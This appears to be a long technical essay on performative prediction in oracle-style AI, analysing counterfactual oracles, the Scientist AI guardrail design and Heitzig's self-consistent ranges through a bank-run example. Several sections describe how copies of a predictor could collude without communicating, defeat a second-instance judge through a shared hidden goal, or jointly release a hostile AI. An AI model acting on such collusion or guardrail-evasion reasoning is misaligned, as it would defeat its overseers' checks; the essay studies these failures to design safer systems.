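In the bank example, the outcome depends on the default. If the default is silence, the other oracle's best response is 0.20. Publishing 0.20 would raise the probability of failure to 0.30, so this oracle answers 0.30. If the default is 0.95, the other oracle responds with 0.94, and this oracle also answers 0.94. The rule prevents the oracles from making a deal, but the choice of default may still determine whether there is a run.

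The method has other drawbacks. The oracle starts from a false assumption about its own answer, so it may predict the other oracles wrongly. It also has to recognise bluffs, because a rival could pretend that it will send the dangerous message whatever happens. Finally, it has to tell itself apart from its copies. If it can't, it may choose the policy that would be best for all of them, and so coordinate with them again.

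A comment on Armstrong's post described a failure that can occur even if the oracles neither trade nor try to get a high score. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating the world without itself. In the first oracle's simulation, the crop forecast contains the code of a hostile AI, which takes over and makes share prices spell out the same code. In the second oracle's simulation, the share price forecast contains the code, and the AI makes crop yields spell it out. Each oracle correctly predicts what would happen in its own absence, and together they release the AI. This failure has the same structure as the newspaper and broadcaster example, but the self-consistent answer is much worse.

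The same commenter suggested that the oracle, within its simulation, search for every computation with the same logical structure as itself and blank out the result, in addition to deleting its own output. The commenter compared this to simulating a world in which every attempt to calculate the millionth digit of pi gives 7, so that even the mathematics books there give 7. This would remove the evidential link, but nobody has a precise test for which computations count as the same. A rival system trained on similar data might give nearly the same forecasts through quite different calculations.

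### When the imagined world contains other AI systems

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a predictor that completes text by inferring what kind of world would have produced it. Users could ask it for the research that people would write in an imagined situation. The danger is that the predictor infers that an AI wrote the research, and then imitates that AI.

In an early example from the paper, GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, wrote a short article under the title "The future of AI". When the researchers had it predict the author at the end of the article, it answered "an AI writer". According to the paper, the problem will probably grow as AI improves. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was probably the work of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer's.

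This problem is worse when the user asks about text that humans are unlikely to produce. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and predicts that such an AI would produce whatever text the user asks about. If humans would produce the text with probability 1 in 100, the predictor gives about a 9% chance that it came from the AI, but if humans would produce it with probability 1 in 10,000, that chance rises to about 91%. Adding conditions about the future can't reduce the risk below the chance that such an AI already exists, because the AI could have faked the evidence that those conditions were met.

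A bank forecast is a much more ordinary request, but the premise that keeps the forecast from influencing its own outcome may still be strange. People rarely ignore powerful forecasting systems, so a predictor told that everyone has ignored them may suspect that something unusual has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* prefers a version of the counterfactual oracle's random draw, in which people commit in advance to ignoring the output if a certain number comes up. This makes the premise less strange, provided the predictor believes that nobody has tampered with the draw.

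Other systems would still be running. Suppose the newspaper deletes its copy's forecast, but a rival company's system has correctly predicted that the forecast would be 0.95, and a website publishes that prediction. Depositors start a bank run even though nobody has read the original forecast. The paper describes such predictions as "reflected" by other models, and concludes that it is probably necessary to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems. Even without this particular model, similarly trained models could give similar answers, and a predictor that took this into account could again choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

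Splitting a task into a series of questions can create a similar problem if each answer becomes part of the next question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that a system that cares only about its current score might still choose early answers that make later questions easier, as long as it is unsure which question in the series it is answering.

### A second instance as judge

The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI uses a second copy of the system as a safeguard. The first instance answers a question assuming that its answer has no influence. The second instance then estimates whether revealing that answer would cause harm, without changing it. For the weaker bank in the earlier example, the second instance would predict that publishing the first one's correct answer of 0.55 would start a run, and the scaffold would withhold the answer.

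A reader on LessWrong objected that the proposal's counterfactual questions fail if the instances collude. The first instance could give a harmful answer while claiming to ignore its influence, and the second could approve it. They wouldn't need to exchange messages, because each could work out what an identical system would do. The reader also thought that broad skill at prediction would be enough for a system to learn to get around most guardrails, since it would have to understand how deceptive agents behave.

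Knowing how to collude doesn't give a system a reason to do so. Another commenter defended the design by arguing that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes, especially distant ones that the system can influence. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to avoid rewarding outcomes. The same reply is more explicit in the 2026 design, although Bengio and colleagues don't discuss collusion between instances. They want a "disinterested" predictor, which has no stake in the effects of its answers, and the predictor is also stateless. Two such predictors would have no reason to collude and no memory in which to keep track of a plan.

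This is a good answer to deliberate collusion if training really produces a disinterested predictor. If training fails to do that, it fails in every copy. Two copies of a network with a hidden goal already share that goal, so they don't have to find each other and agree on one, as two people who wanted to cheat together would. The second instance therefore provides little protection against the failure that would matter most.

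Copies can also make the same unintentional mistake. If two judges each miss 5% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25%, but two identical judges given the same question will both miss the full 5%. The second instance in the 2025 proposal does somewhat better because it gets a different question from the first. But if the network underestimates how easily depositors panic, that error will affect both answers. A judge trained separately on different data would make fewer of the same mistakes.

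Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 guarantee for a single predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact. In their framework, a predictor is a function from questions to probabilities, so a thousand servers running the same network seem to count as one predictor. Rival companies' systems count as separate predictors, as do successive versions trained on different data.

Two rival systems can do harm together even if each follows the rules. Suppose both are considering publicly forecasting a 0.95 probability that the bank will fail, and either forecast alone would start the run. If one company publishes, the bank fails with probability 0.95 whether or not the other also publishes. The other's guardrail correctly estimates that its own forecast adds nothing to the risk, and releases it. The same reasoning applies to the first company's forecast, so each company can truthfully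 say that its forecast made no difference. The whole-deployment baseline doesn't prevent this, because it removes only one company's answers.

If both systems withhold their forecasts, by contrast, publishing either one would add 4.33 to the log-odds of failure, so each guardrail continues to block publication. Both publishing and both withholding are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the probability each system assigns to the other publishing. With a threshold of 0.5, a guardrail would release the forecast only if it put that probability at 96% or higher. This makes an accidental run less likely, but one early mistake by either company could be enough to justify the other's forecast.

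### Removing the others, going back in time, or modelling them

The most direct remedy is to remove every copy from the imagined world. For the bank, this gives 0.20 again and leaves the predictor no choice. But the questioner has to specify which systems to remove, and the more earlier versions and rivals the list includes, the less the imagined world resembles the real one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests imagining events that would have held back AI, such as a disaster that destroys the factories that make computer chips. A disaster on that scale would also change the bank's chances of survival. Imposing the silence as an intervention removes the need to explain it, but the predictor then needs to know how banks and depositors would behave without systems they may have relied on for years.

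Another remedy is to choose a date before these systems existed, train a predictor only on records up to that date, and ask how likely a bank with the same accounts would have been to fail in the following year. No forecast published by such a system could have affected the outcome, and the premise describes a world that existed. But people usually want to know about next year, under new regulations and with depositors who can withdraw money by phone. Training on newer data and then asking about the past would keep more information, but the predictor would have to ignore much of what it had learned. It might also use its own existence as evidence of how events must turn out, and predict histories that lead to its creation.

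The remaining option is to keep the other systems in the question and specify their forecasts. The predictor can report that the bank will fail with probability 0.30 if the broadcaster's forecast is below 0.5, and 0.95 otherwise. Both figures describe the reader's own world, where the broadcaster exists. With ten systems, each giving a high or a low forecast, there would be 1,024 combinations, although two cases would be enough if depositors reacted only to the most alarming forecast.

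Someone who wants a single number still needs to know the other systems' answers. The predictor can estimate the answer of a rival with a published record the same way it would estimate what a newspaper or a central bank will say. To predict the answer of an identical copy given the same question, it has to predict its own answer, and again either 0.30 or 0.95 would be correct if the copy gave that number too.

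## Treating the system's own answer as an intervention, 2026

In the 2026 designs, the predictor no longer has to work out what its own answer will be, because the question states it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues asked how likely the bank was to fail if the forecast had no influence. The new questions are how likely the bank is to fail if the published forecast is 0.10, then 0.20, and so on up to 0.95. Unlike the 2025 question, the one that states the number actually published describes the world that readers of the forecast live in.

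Fornasiere and colleagues described this approach in March 2026. During training, they ask for the probability of an event if the system were to answer q, even though its real answer might be different. They repeat the question for different values of q. If the question already specifies an answer of 0.95, the predictor doesn't choose that answer, so it can only be right or wrong about what the answer would lead to. Their overview is non-technical, and they leave open the problem of how to evaluate such questions accurately.

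### What Requirement 3.28 demands

Later in 2026, Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into a formal condition, Requirement 3.28. The predictor must give correct values for

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)).

This is the probability of y in context x if the scaffold releases q when asked how likely a is in context b. The two questions can be the same, as when y and a are both the bank's failure. If y is instead a fall in the currency, the formula gives the effect of the bank forecast on the currency. The guardrail uses questions of this kind to estimate harm.

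The requirement also bars learning signals from passing back through the predictor's released answers, though the predictor may simulate chains of events that include them. Suppose in a simulation the scaffold releases a forecast of 0.30 for the bank, some depositors withdraw their money, the currency dips, and the predictor gets the size of the dip wrong. Training may correct how the predictor forecasts the currency from the withdrawals, but it must not change the bank forecast to make the currency easier to predict. The same ban applies when the system refines an answer at run time without changing the network.

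This is the stop-gradient that Oesterheld and colleagues analysed, extended from recorded outcomes to imagined ones. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio had already said that training must exclude anticipated interactions with the world as well as real ones. He also described a predictor that anticipates the future after "conditioning on" its own deployment. The 2026 paper requires an intervention instead, and conditioning and intervening can give very different answers.

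### When a model takes its own output as evidence

For this point, Bengio and colleagues draw on *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which explains the difference with two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network learns from records of the expert's play, which show that the box the expert opened always held the prize but leave out what the expert knew.

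The network predicts well when it watches an expert play, because the expert always opens the box with the prize. But suppose the network now plays the game itself, with no information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own pick the way it treated the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have for box 2, when the correct probability is one half.

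Let θ be the prize's location, a the box opened and o what is inside. Conditioning on the choice gives

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a),

and intervening on it gives

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ),

where both sums run over the possible locations. Only the last factor differs. Conditioning uses beliefs about the prize after seeing the choice, and intervening uses the beliefs from before it. The expert's choice depended on the prize's location, so it was evidence about the location. The network's random choice didn't.

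Another of their examples shows how persistent the mistake can be. A gambling machine has five arms, and the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert in the model picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose the network tries arm 3 and wins nothing. This loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by three. But if the network counts its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall and the network becomes more confident in an arm that just lost. In three runs of 20 rounds, the version that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong arm twice. The version that treated its choices as interventions was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three. Three runs prove little, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

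*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this problem in language models. If a model has too little information to identify a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell", that name becomes part of the text it has to continue, and it then predicts text as though Maxwell were the author. A larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the model is correctly predicting its training data, in which people who wrote "Maxwell" usually had a reason to.

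Language-model agents show signs of something similar. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice action was correct, which moved the agent towards that action. Comparison with neutral sentences indicated that the shift came mainly from the sentence's content rather than from the presence of extra text.

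### The bank's hidden loans

In the bank example, the hidden fact could be bad loans. Suppose that 10% of banks like this one have them and that the chance of failure depends on both the loans and the forecast.

| Type of bank | No forecast | Forecast below 0.5 | Forecast of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (90%) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.945 |
| Hidden bad loans (10%) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

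The example uses the averages throughout. Suppose also that the training records come from human forecasters who had seen the accounts. They published forecasts of 0.5 or more for 90% of the banks with bad loans and 2% of the sound ones.

Someone who reads a forecast of 0.95 from one of these people should raise the probability of bad loans from 0.10 to 0.83. But when the scaffold tries out 0.95 as one candidate among many, the probability of bad loans should stay at 0.10, because nobody has looked at the accounts. The probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.945 + 0.1 × 0.995, or 0.95. A predictor that treated the candidate as evidence about bad loans would give 0.99. For forecasts below 0.5, it would give 0.26 instead of 0.30.

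These errors are small only because the run ruins sound and unsound banks alike. Suppose the forecast goes into a private file and affects nobody. The correct probability is then 0.20, whatever number is filed. A predictor that treats the number as evidence gives 0.57 if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and 0.16 if it is lower. Both 0.57 and 0.16 appear self-consistent, since each matches the probability computed by assuming it is the forecast. The correct answer, 0.20, does not, because assuming a forecast of 0.20 gives 0.16. Confusing an intervention with evidence therefore produces two seemingly consistent answers, both wrong, even though the forecast has no influence.

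If the context already contains complete and honest accounts, the two readings agree, because the forecast adds no information. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about a player who can see where the prize is.

The rule that a do(...) clause may change probabilities only for later events depends on how Bengio and colleagues define past and future. They count anything that could have helped cause a record in the training data as past, and everything else as future. Bad loans that affected last year's published accounts are past. But loans that the bank made after the data set closed and before the forecast came out count as future, so this rule alone would let the forecast change their probability. The broader requirement that answers be correct prevents this, since a forecast can't cause loans made before it. A test of the predictor should include facts from the period between the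 data set's closing and the forecast.

An unexplained answer can also make the predictor wrong about later answers. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in which playing three diamonds always wins, while opening with a heart wins half the time. A model trained on random players and asked to imitate a winner opens with a heart two thirds of the time, because most random players who open with a diamond don't go on to play two more. Similarly, the predictor might treat a forecast of 0.95 with no support in the accounts as evidence of a careless forecaster. It might then predict careless forecasts in the following weeks, even though the intervention is supposed to change one answer and leave the rule for the others alone.

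### One correct answer for each q

If the predictor reads the interventions correctly, it gives the scaffold a list like this one. The first row assumes that depositors don't notice a missing forecast.

| Answer set in the question | Probability of hidden bad loans | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| noprediction | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
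| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Each row has a single correct answer, which follows from the prior and the data. In the row for 0.70, the predictor's answer is 0.95, which is correct because publishing 0.70 would lead to failure with probability 0.95. The two numbers don't have to agree, so computing the training target doesn't require solving an equation in which the answer appears on both sides.

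Self-consistency matters only when the scaffold compares the first and last columns to find an answer it can publish. Both 0.30 and 0.95 match, so the scaffold has to choose between them. Publishing still influences depositors as much as before, but if the predictor's list is accurate, code that people can inspect now makes the choice.

The list also has to stay inside the scaffold, because publishing the whole list would be another release with its own effects. Depositors who saw it would learn that a run was possible and might react to that.

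Bengio and colleagues define the posterior for statements in a formal language that doesn't include do(...). Their result that the training target is unique therefore covers ordinary questions but not, strictly speaking, the ones in the table. They suggest fixing this in a standard way, by adding variables that describe how an outcome would respond to each setting. With two ranges of forecast, there would be four types of bank: those that fail either way, survive either way, fail only after an alarming forecast, or fail only after a mild one. The answer for do(Q̃ = 0.95) would then be the total probability of the two types that fail after an alarming forecast. Bengio and colleagues leave the full treatment to later work.

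### Teaching the difference

A network has to learn this distinction. Ortega and colleagues say that an observed symbol and the same symbol set from outside are best treated as two different symbols, and that the network has to learn about each separately. Three yes/no symbols can form 8 different histories, or 64 if each symbol can be either observed or set.

They propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The network makes a choice, which goes into its history, and then an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals the right choice. The network's score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice, not on its own choice. The method therefore needs such an expert during training, and none exists for most questions that people would put to a Scientist AI.

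Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own actions and their results, which requires no expert. They prove that repeated retraining removes this kind of delusion in the limit, and they confirm that it helps in small networks trained on simple games. With this method, a bank forecaster would publish forecasts, observe which banks failed and train on the outcomes. But Scientist AI training forbids this loop because it would let the effects of published answers influence the predictor, so the design has to teach the distinction without the best-supported remedy.

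Bengio and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is to generate examples from small causal graphs sampled during training. For the bank, it could work like this:

1. Sample a graph in which bad loans influence both the forecast and the bank's failure, and the forecast influences withdrawals, which also influence failure.
2. For an ordinary example, simulate everything and record the forecast as an observation.
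3. For an intervention, delete the arrow from the loans to the forecast, set the forecast to q, simulate the rest and record the forecast with the do(...) notation.
4. Train the predictor on both kinds of example.

The two kinds of example give different probabilities for the loans, 0.83 after an observed alarm and 0.10 after an imposed one, so the network has to learn what the notation means. But these examples have the same weakness as the synthetic ones in the 2025 design. If the sampled graphs leave out withdrawals, the network will learn that alarming forecasts are harmless.

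The other suggestion is to stage small, real cases in which a prediction can affect its own outcome, and add the results to the data set. For example, a canteen could display a "predicted" queue length that a computer picks at random each day, then count the people who come. Because the number is random, any relationship between it and the actual queue must be caused by displaying it. The experiment would have to end before training began, so that its results were part of the fixed data.

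*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) is somewhat encouraging. It reports that language models can learn to reason about hypothetical changes from examples in their input, and that the diversity of the training data is one of the main factors in how well they do it. Staged cases from one canteen would therefore probably not be enough, and the cases should involve different audiences, subjects and kinds of reaction.

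Researchers could test the result by setting a model's answer to several values and checking which of its other beliefs change. In a similar test, described in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), researchers cut off a model's reasoning just after a mistaken step, replaced its stated confidence with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let it continue. Across 21,200 continuations from four models, the inserted numbers affected what the models did next. A version for the Scientist AI would set the bank forecast to 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95, and check that the probability of withdrawals changes while the probability of bad loans stays the same.

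Nobody appears to have published such a test. The Scientist AI paper is theoretical, and its predictor wouldn't start out as a pre-trained language model, so results from existing models don't transfer directly. But Bengio and colleagues say experiments on a language model fine-tuned with their method could provide evidence, and starting there would take few resources.

### Answers that nobody has released

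A predictor that understands the notation still needs some basis for its numbers. Suppose the data include 1,000 past forecasts and whether each bank failed, but nothing about loans. Of the 108 banks with a forecast of 0.5 or more, 107 failed, as did 228 of the 892 with a lower forecast. At least three explanations fit these records.

| Explanation | Failure if someone sets a forecast below 0.5 | Failure if someone sets 0.5 or more |
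|---|---|---|
| Forecasters foresaw the failures, and forecasts had no effect | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hidden loans and runs both mattered | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Forecasters knew nothing, and forecasts caused the whole difference | 0.26 | 0.99 |

A million more records of the same kind would fit all three equally well, because the people who produce such records act on something the records leave out. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem isn't a shortage of data. They conclude that a system learning from such records needs causal models that propose the missing factors, and that how to build this into training is an open problem.

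The Scientist AI's prior over causal models is meant to supply them. Other evidence, such as accounts published after a bank failed or whether withdrawals began before or after the forecast, can then help distinguish the explanations. If nothing distinguishes them and they are equally probable, the posterior gives 0.76 for a forecast of 0.5 or more. This average is honest but isn't correct under any of the three explanations. Bengio and colleagues accept this limit, since they define honesty relative to the posterior rather than the unknown truth.

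Knowing about the loans helps only if the forecasters sometimes made mistakes. In the example, they gave alarming forecasts to 2% of sound banks, or 18 of every 1,000 banks overall. If they had never done so, there would be no record of how a sound bank fares after an alarm, and the records would be consistent with any answer for do(Q̃ = 0.95) from 0.10 to 1.00. The more careful past forecasters were, the less we can learn from their records about the effects of a reckless forecast. A guardrail makes this worse because it withholds the answers most likely to do harm.

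Bengio and colleagues connect new situations with old ones by requiring every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable. If depositors react to an AI's forecast through the same mechanism as to a rating agency's downgrade, records of downgrades are evidence about how they will react to the forecast. The justification is that causal laws don't change over time, which is convincing for physics. But for depositors, the mechanism would have to include how much they trust the source, and there are no records of people responding to a forecaster they trust more than any human one. Even if a suitable past case exists, as the requirement assumes, the predictor still has to work out which one it is.

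Experiments can fill only part of the gap. The scaffold could vary its forecasts slightly at random, publishing 0.27 or 0.33 instead of 0.30. The failure rate would stay at 0.30, so the operators would learn that small changes don't matter, but not that a forecast of 0.5 would start a bank run. To measure the run directly, they would have to publish alarming forecasts about randomly chosen sound banks, and about 95% of those banks would fail.

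The predictor could also overestimate the harm of a useful answer indefinitely, because the scaffold would keep withholding the answer and no outcome would ever reveal the error. If the predictor instead underestimates the harm and the scaffold releases the answer, a later version can learn from the recorded damage.

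## Choosing among several answers that would each come true

The predictor's list for the bank shows that 0.30 and 0.95 would both come true if published, but the scaffold can release only one of them. In the 2026 design, ordinary code chooses between them by following rules people have written down. Heitzig instead proposes publishing a range of probabilities, calculated by a rule that leaves no choice to make.

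### Finding the candidates

The 2026 design requires a released number to be self-consistent (the "performative prediction consistency constraint" in Definition 3.41). For example, a share-price forecast should match the price after traders have seen the forecast.

The scaffold can look for solutions by asking the predictor about every possible forecast. With whole percentages from 1 to 99, this takes 99 questions. A quicker method is to start with a guess, ask what would happen if it were published, and repeat the question with the result, but the starting guess then determines which solution the scaffold finds. A programmer who starts at 0.50 because it is the midpoint will get 0.95 every time, and may never realise that this choice causes bank runs.

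Requirement 5.19 is meant to prevent such accidents. Every selection made outside the predictor, including the choice between self-consistent answers, must follow explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include how well the predictor fits its fixed training data, its results on a fixed set of tests, the difference between a forecast and the probability the event would have if the forecast were published, and the predicted chance of a listed harm.

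Of these criteria, only the chance of harm can distinguish between the bank's two answers. Both answers come from the same predictor, so its record on past data doesn't favor either one, and both have a mismatch of zero.

### Preferring the less harmful answer

If the harmful event is the bank's failure, the scaffold publishes 0.30. With 1,000 such banks, about 300 would fail instead of 950, so the tie-break decides whether about 650 banks fail. This is a choice about what should happen in the world, as it would have been if the predictor had made it, but people can read the rule, object to it and change it without retraining anything. They can also check in the scaffold's records whether it followed the rule.

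The outcome depends on how the designers define harm. In the earlier version of the example, 10% of these banks have hidden bad loans. Suppose a regulator is most worried about unsound banks that stay open and keep taking deposits. The probability that the bank has bad loans and is still open after a year is 2.5% if the scaffold publishes 0.30, but 0.05% if it publishes 0.95. If the designers count this as the harm, the same rule publishes 0.95, and the run ruins about 95% of the sound banks as well. Both versions of the rule are explicit, and either might pass an audit.

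Auditors also have to understand what a criterion does, because a bad one can sound harmless. For the bank, "Prefer the forecast with the lowest expected error" selects 0.95, just as scoring the predictor on outcomes did. The design doesn't include this criterion among its examples, but they aren't a complete list. A scaffold that used it would steer events towards predictable outcomes even if the predictor had no such tendency.

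The harm estimates come from the predictor, so they contain its errors. If the scaffold compares many candidates with similar estimates and picks the one with the lowest, it will tend to select one whose harm the predictor has underestimated. This hardly matters when the estimates are as far apart as 0.30 and 0.95.

### Two definitions of the released number

The 2026 design defines the released value, q, in two different ways. In Definition 5.9, which gives the guardrail formula, q is the number the scaffold chooses as an exact or approximate solution of the consistency constraint. In Definition 5.11, which describes the complete system with its guardrail, q is Q(y | x), the predictor's answer to the question without any do(...) clause.

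These numbers can be far apart. Suppose the predictor assigns equal probability to an alarming forecast and a mild one. Its answer to the plain question is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.625. Publishing 0.625 would start a run and raise the probability of failure to 0.95.

Now suppose silence would alarm depositors and leave the bank with a 0.50 chance of failing. With a threshold of 0.5 in log-odds, a scaffold that follows Definition 5.9 can publish 0.30, which is safer than silence. Under Definition 5.11, the guardrail correctly flags 0.625 as harmful and withholds it, so the bank's chance of failure stays at 0.50. If the designers had instead listed a harm that the forecast doesn't affect, the scaffold would publish 0.625 and be wrong by more than 30 percentage points.

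Definition 5.11 could also return the choice to the predictor. If the predictor is certain that the scaffold will publish whatever it computes, only 0.30 and 0.95 are consistent answers to the plain question, and the predictor has to choose one. Using the scaffold's chosen value in both definitions fixes this, but the safety of the guarded system then depends on the selection rule as well as the predictor, so a safety argument has to cover both.

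### When no answer is consistent

For the reversed bank, where the central bank steps in only after an alarming forecast, no number satisfies the constraint. The 2026 design allows the scaffold to release the number with approximately the smallest mismatch. Forecasts below 0.50 lead to a failure probability of 0.95, so they are at least 45 points too low. A forecast of 0.50 leads to a failure probability of 0.30, a mismatch of 20 points. The scaffold therefore publishes 0.50, the central bank steps in, and the bank probably survives.

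That good result is partly luck, because the smallest-mismatch rule is based only on accuracy, not harm. Suppose the central bank's help were more effective and lowered the probability of failure to 0.05, while a bank without help failed with probability 0.70. A forecast of 0.50 would be 45 percentage points too high, and a forecast of 0.49 would be 21 points too low. The scaffold would therefore publish 0.49, and the bank would be 14 times as likely to fail as after a forecast of 0.50. The designers would need to decide how much inaccuracy to accept for a better outcome, or have the scaffold abstain.

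### The answer that commits least

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest breaking ties with a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that "commits the least about the future". They don't define this further. One natural reading is the most uncertain (highest-entropy) forecast, which for a yes/no question is the one closest to 0.5. The table compares this rule with two others, for the original bank and for a bank whose self-consistent answers are 0.05 and 0.70.

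| Rule | Answers 0.30 and 0.95 | Answers 0.05 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected error | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lowest chance of failure | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Most uncertain forecast | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At a self-consistent answer, the expected logarithmic loss equals the entropy, so the most uncertain such answer always has the worst expected score. A rule that chooses it therefore can't serve a hidden goal of making the world more predictable. But the rule still influences outcomes. It saves the original bank and probably ruins the other one, and across thousands of questions it would make the world less predictable.

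It also doesn't always give an answer, because forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 are equally uncertain. The wording could also be read as covering uncertainty about the whole economy, not just the bank. A run settles the bank's fate but may leave the future of other banks and the currency much less certain, so the forecast that leaves the most uncertainty about the bank may not leave the most about the economy.

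### Publishing a range

Heitzig wants an oracle to publish a range, or more generally a set, of probabilities, which must remain correct after people have heard it. The rule that determines this set can't refer to which outcomes are desirable.

The main example is the founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her chance of success is 0.40 if she hears nothing and g(p) if she hears a single number p, where g is a smooth curve that rises from 0.05 to 0.95. The three self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, where g(p) = p. Between 0.8 and 0.9, g(p) stays so close to p that a scaffold with a tolerance of one percentage point would accept anything from about 0.76 to 0.93, as well as a few values around 0.10.

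If she hears several numbers, she reacts to the midpoint m between the lowest and the highest, but the uncertainty pulls her chance back towards 0.40. The pull is stronger when the distance w between the lowest and the highest is larger:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.40,

where C is the set she hears.

Listing all three self-consistent answers fails. If the founder hears "0.1, 0.8 or 0.9", she succeeds with probability 0.41, which isn't on the list. Adding 0.41 makes the list correct, but the oracle would still be free to choose among many other correct sets, including the set containing only 0.9, the set containing only 0.1, and the range from 0 to 1, which is always correct but gives her no information.

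Heitzig therefore imposes a stronger condition. A reader who hears a range may act on only part of it, such as its upper end. Let F(C) be the set of all probabilities that could result if the reader heard some part of C, or no answer at all (the empty part). C is "strongly self-consistent" if F(C) = C, meaning that C contains all of these probabilities and no others.

This excludes the set containing only 0.9, because the founder's chance is 0.40 if she hears nothing. It also excludes the range from 0 to 1, because nothing she could hear would raise her chance above 0.95. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets the condition.

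### Why a smallest set exists

The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a general result about ordered collections, guarantees that there is a smallest set. It applies because F is monotone, meaning that enlarging C adds parts and so never shrinks F(C). The proof for this case is short and starts by defining a trap as a set whose every part leads back into the set.

1. The range from 0 to 1 is a trap, so at least one trap exists.
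2. Let M contain the numbers that belong to every trap. Any part of M is also part of every trap, so it leads to a number in every trap, and therefore to a number in M. This makes M a trap, and it is the smallest one.
3. F(M) lies inside M. Since F is monotone, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is a trap too. No trap is smaller than M, so F(M) = M.

M can't be empty, because hearing nothing leads to the baseline, which every trap must contain. Every strongly self-consistent set is a trap, so none is smaller than M.

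The proof doesn't assume that people react smoothly, so it also covers the reversed bank, which has no single consistent forecast. If that bank fails with probability 0.20 without a forecast, and the central bank reacts to the highest number it is given, the smallest set is 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95.

For the founder, the oracle can build the set step by step, starting from the empty set. Announcing the empty set would make her chance 0.40, so 0.40 is the first member. Hearing 0.40 would lower her chance to 0.31, which becomes the second. Hearing only 0.31 would make it 0.23, and hearing both 0.31 and 0.40 would make it 0.27. The numbers approach 0.10 without reaching it, so Heitzig restricts answers to closed sets, which include any number that their members approach. If small changes in the announced set cause only small changes in the reaction, these steps converge on the smallest closed set.

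For the founder, the resulting set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. The steps never reach the optimistic answers, 0.8 and 0.9, because the baseline of 0.40 is below the tipping point at 0.8. Repeated forecasting from just below 0.8 drifts down to 0.1, and from just above it drifts up to 0.9.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A range with scattered extra points is awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be unbroken intervals, and proves a simple formula for them under two conditions. First, the reaction g to single numbers must be continuous and never decrease as the announced number rises. Second, a range must never lead to a probability outside those that its individual members would lead to (no overshoot).

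The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline a to p*, the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. The search starts with the single point a. Only the ends of an interval matter under these conditions, so each step stretches the interval to the next number in the sequence. Because g never decreases, the sequence moves in one direction and can't jump over a self-consistent answer, so it converges to the first one in that direction.

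For the founder, the sequence falls from 0.40 to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and on towards 0.10, so the answer is 0.10 to 0.40. She violates the no-overshoot condition for some ranges close to 1, but this doesn't change the smallest interval.

Heitzig rejects extending the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable answer, because the resulting range may not be self-consistent. For example, if the baseline is 0.60 and the nearest stable answer is 0.90, the range would be 0.60 to 0.90. But if the founder acted on the lower end, her chance would be 0.54, which is outside the range.

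Heitzig also offers a wider variant that treats all the single self-consistent answers alike. It is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all these answers. Such a set exists because each of these answers results from hearing that answer alone, and the baseline results from hearing nothing, so the same procedure can only add to these numbers when it starts from them. For the founder, the wider variant gives 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open whether the smaller or the wider set is the better standard answer.

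### What the rule does to the people who ask

Neither rule gives the oracle any discretion, but the choice of rule makes a large difference to the founder.

| What the founder hears | Her probability of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 (smallest interval) | 0.22 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 (wider variant) | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

The smallest interval nearly halves her chance of success compared with silence, although an answer of 0.90 would also have come true. Choosing 0.90 because it is better for her would reintroduce the kind of discretion the method is meant to remove. The two approaches differ mainly in whether they allow this discretion. The 2026 design lets people build a preference about outcomes into the scaffold, whereas Heitzig's rule depends only on which sets contain which others.

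Treating all the self-consistent answers alike can also cause harm. For the original bank, the wider variant gives an interval of 0.20 to 0.95, and depositors start a run whether they react to its highest number or to its midpoint of about 0.58. The smallest interval, 0.20 to 0.30, doesn't cause a run.

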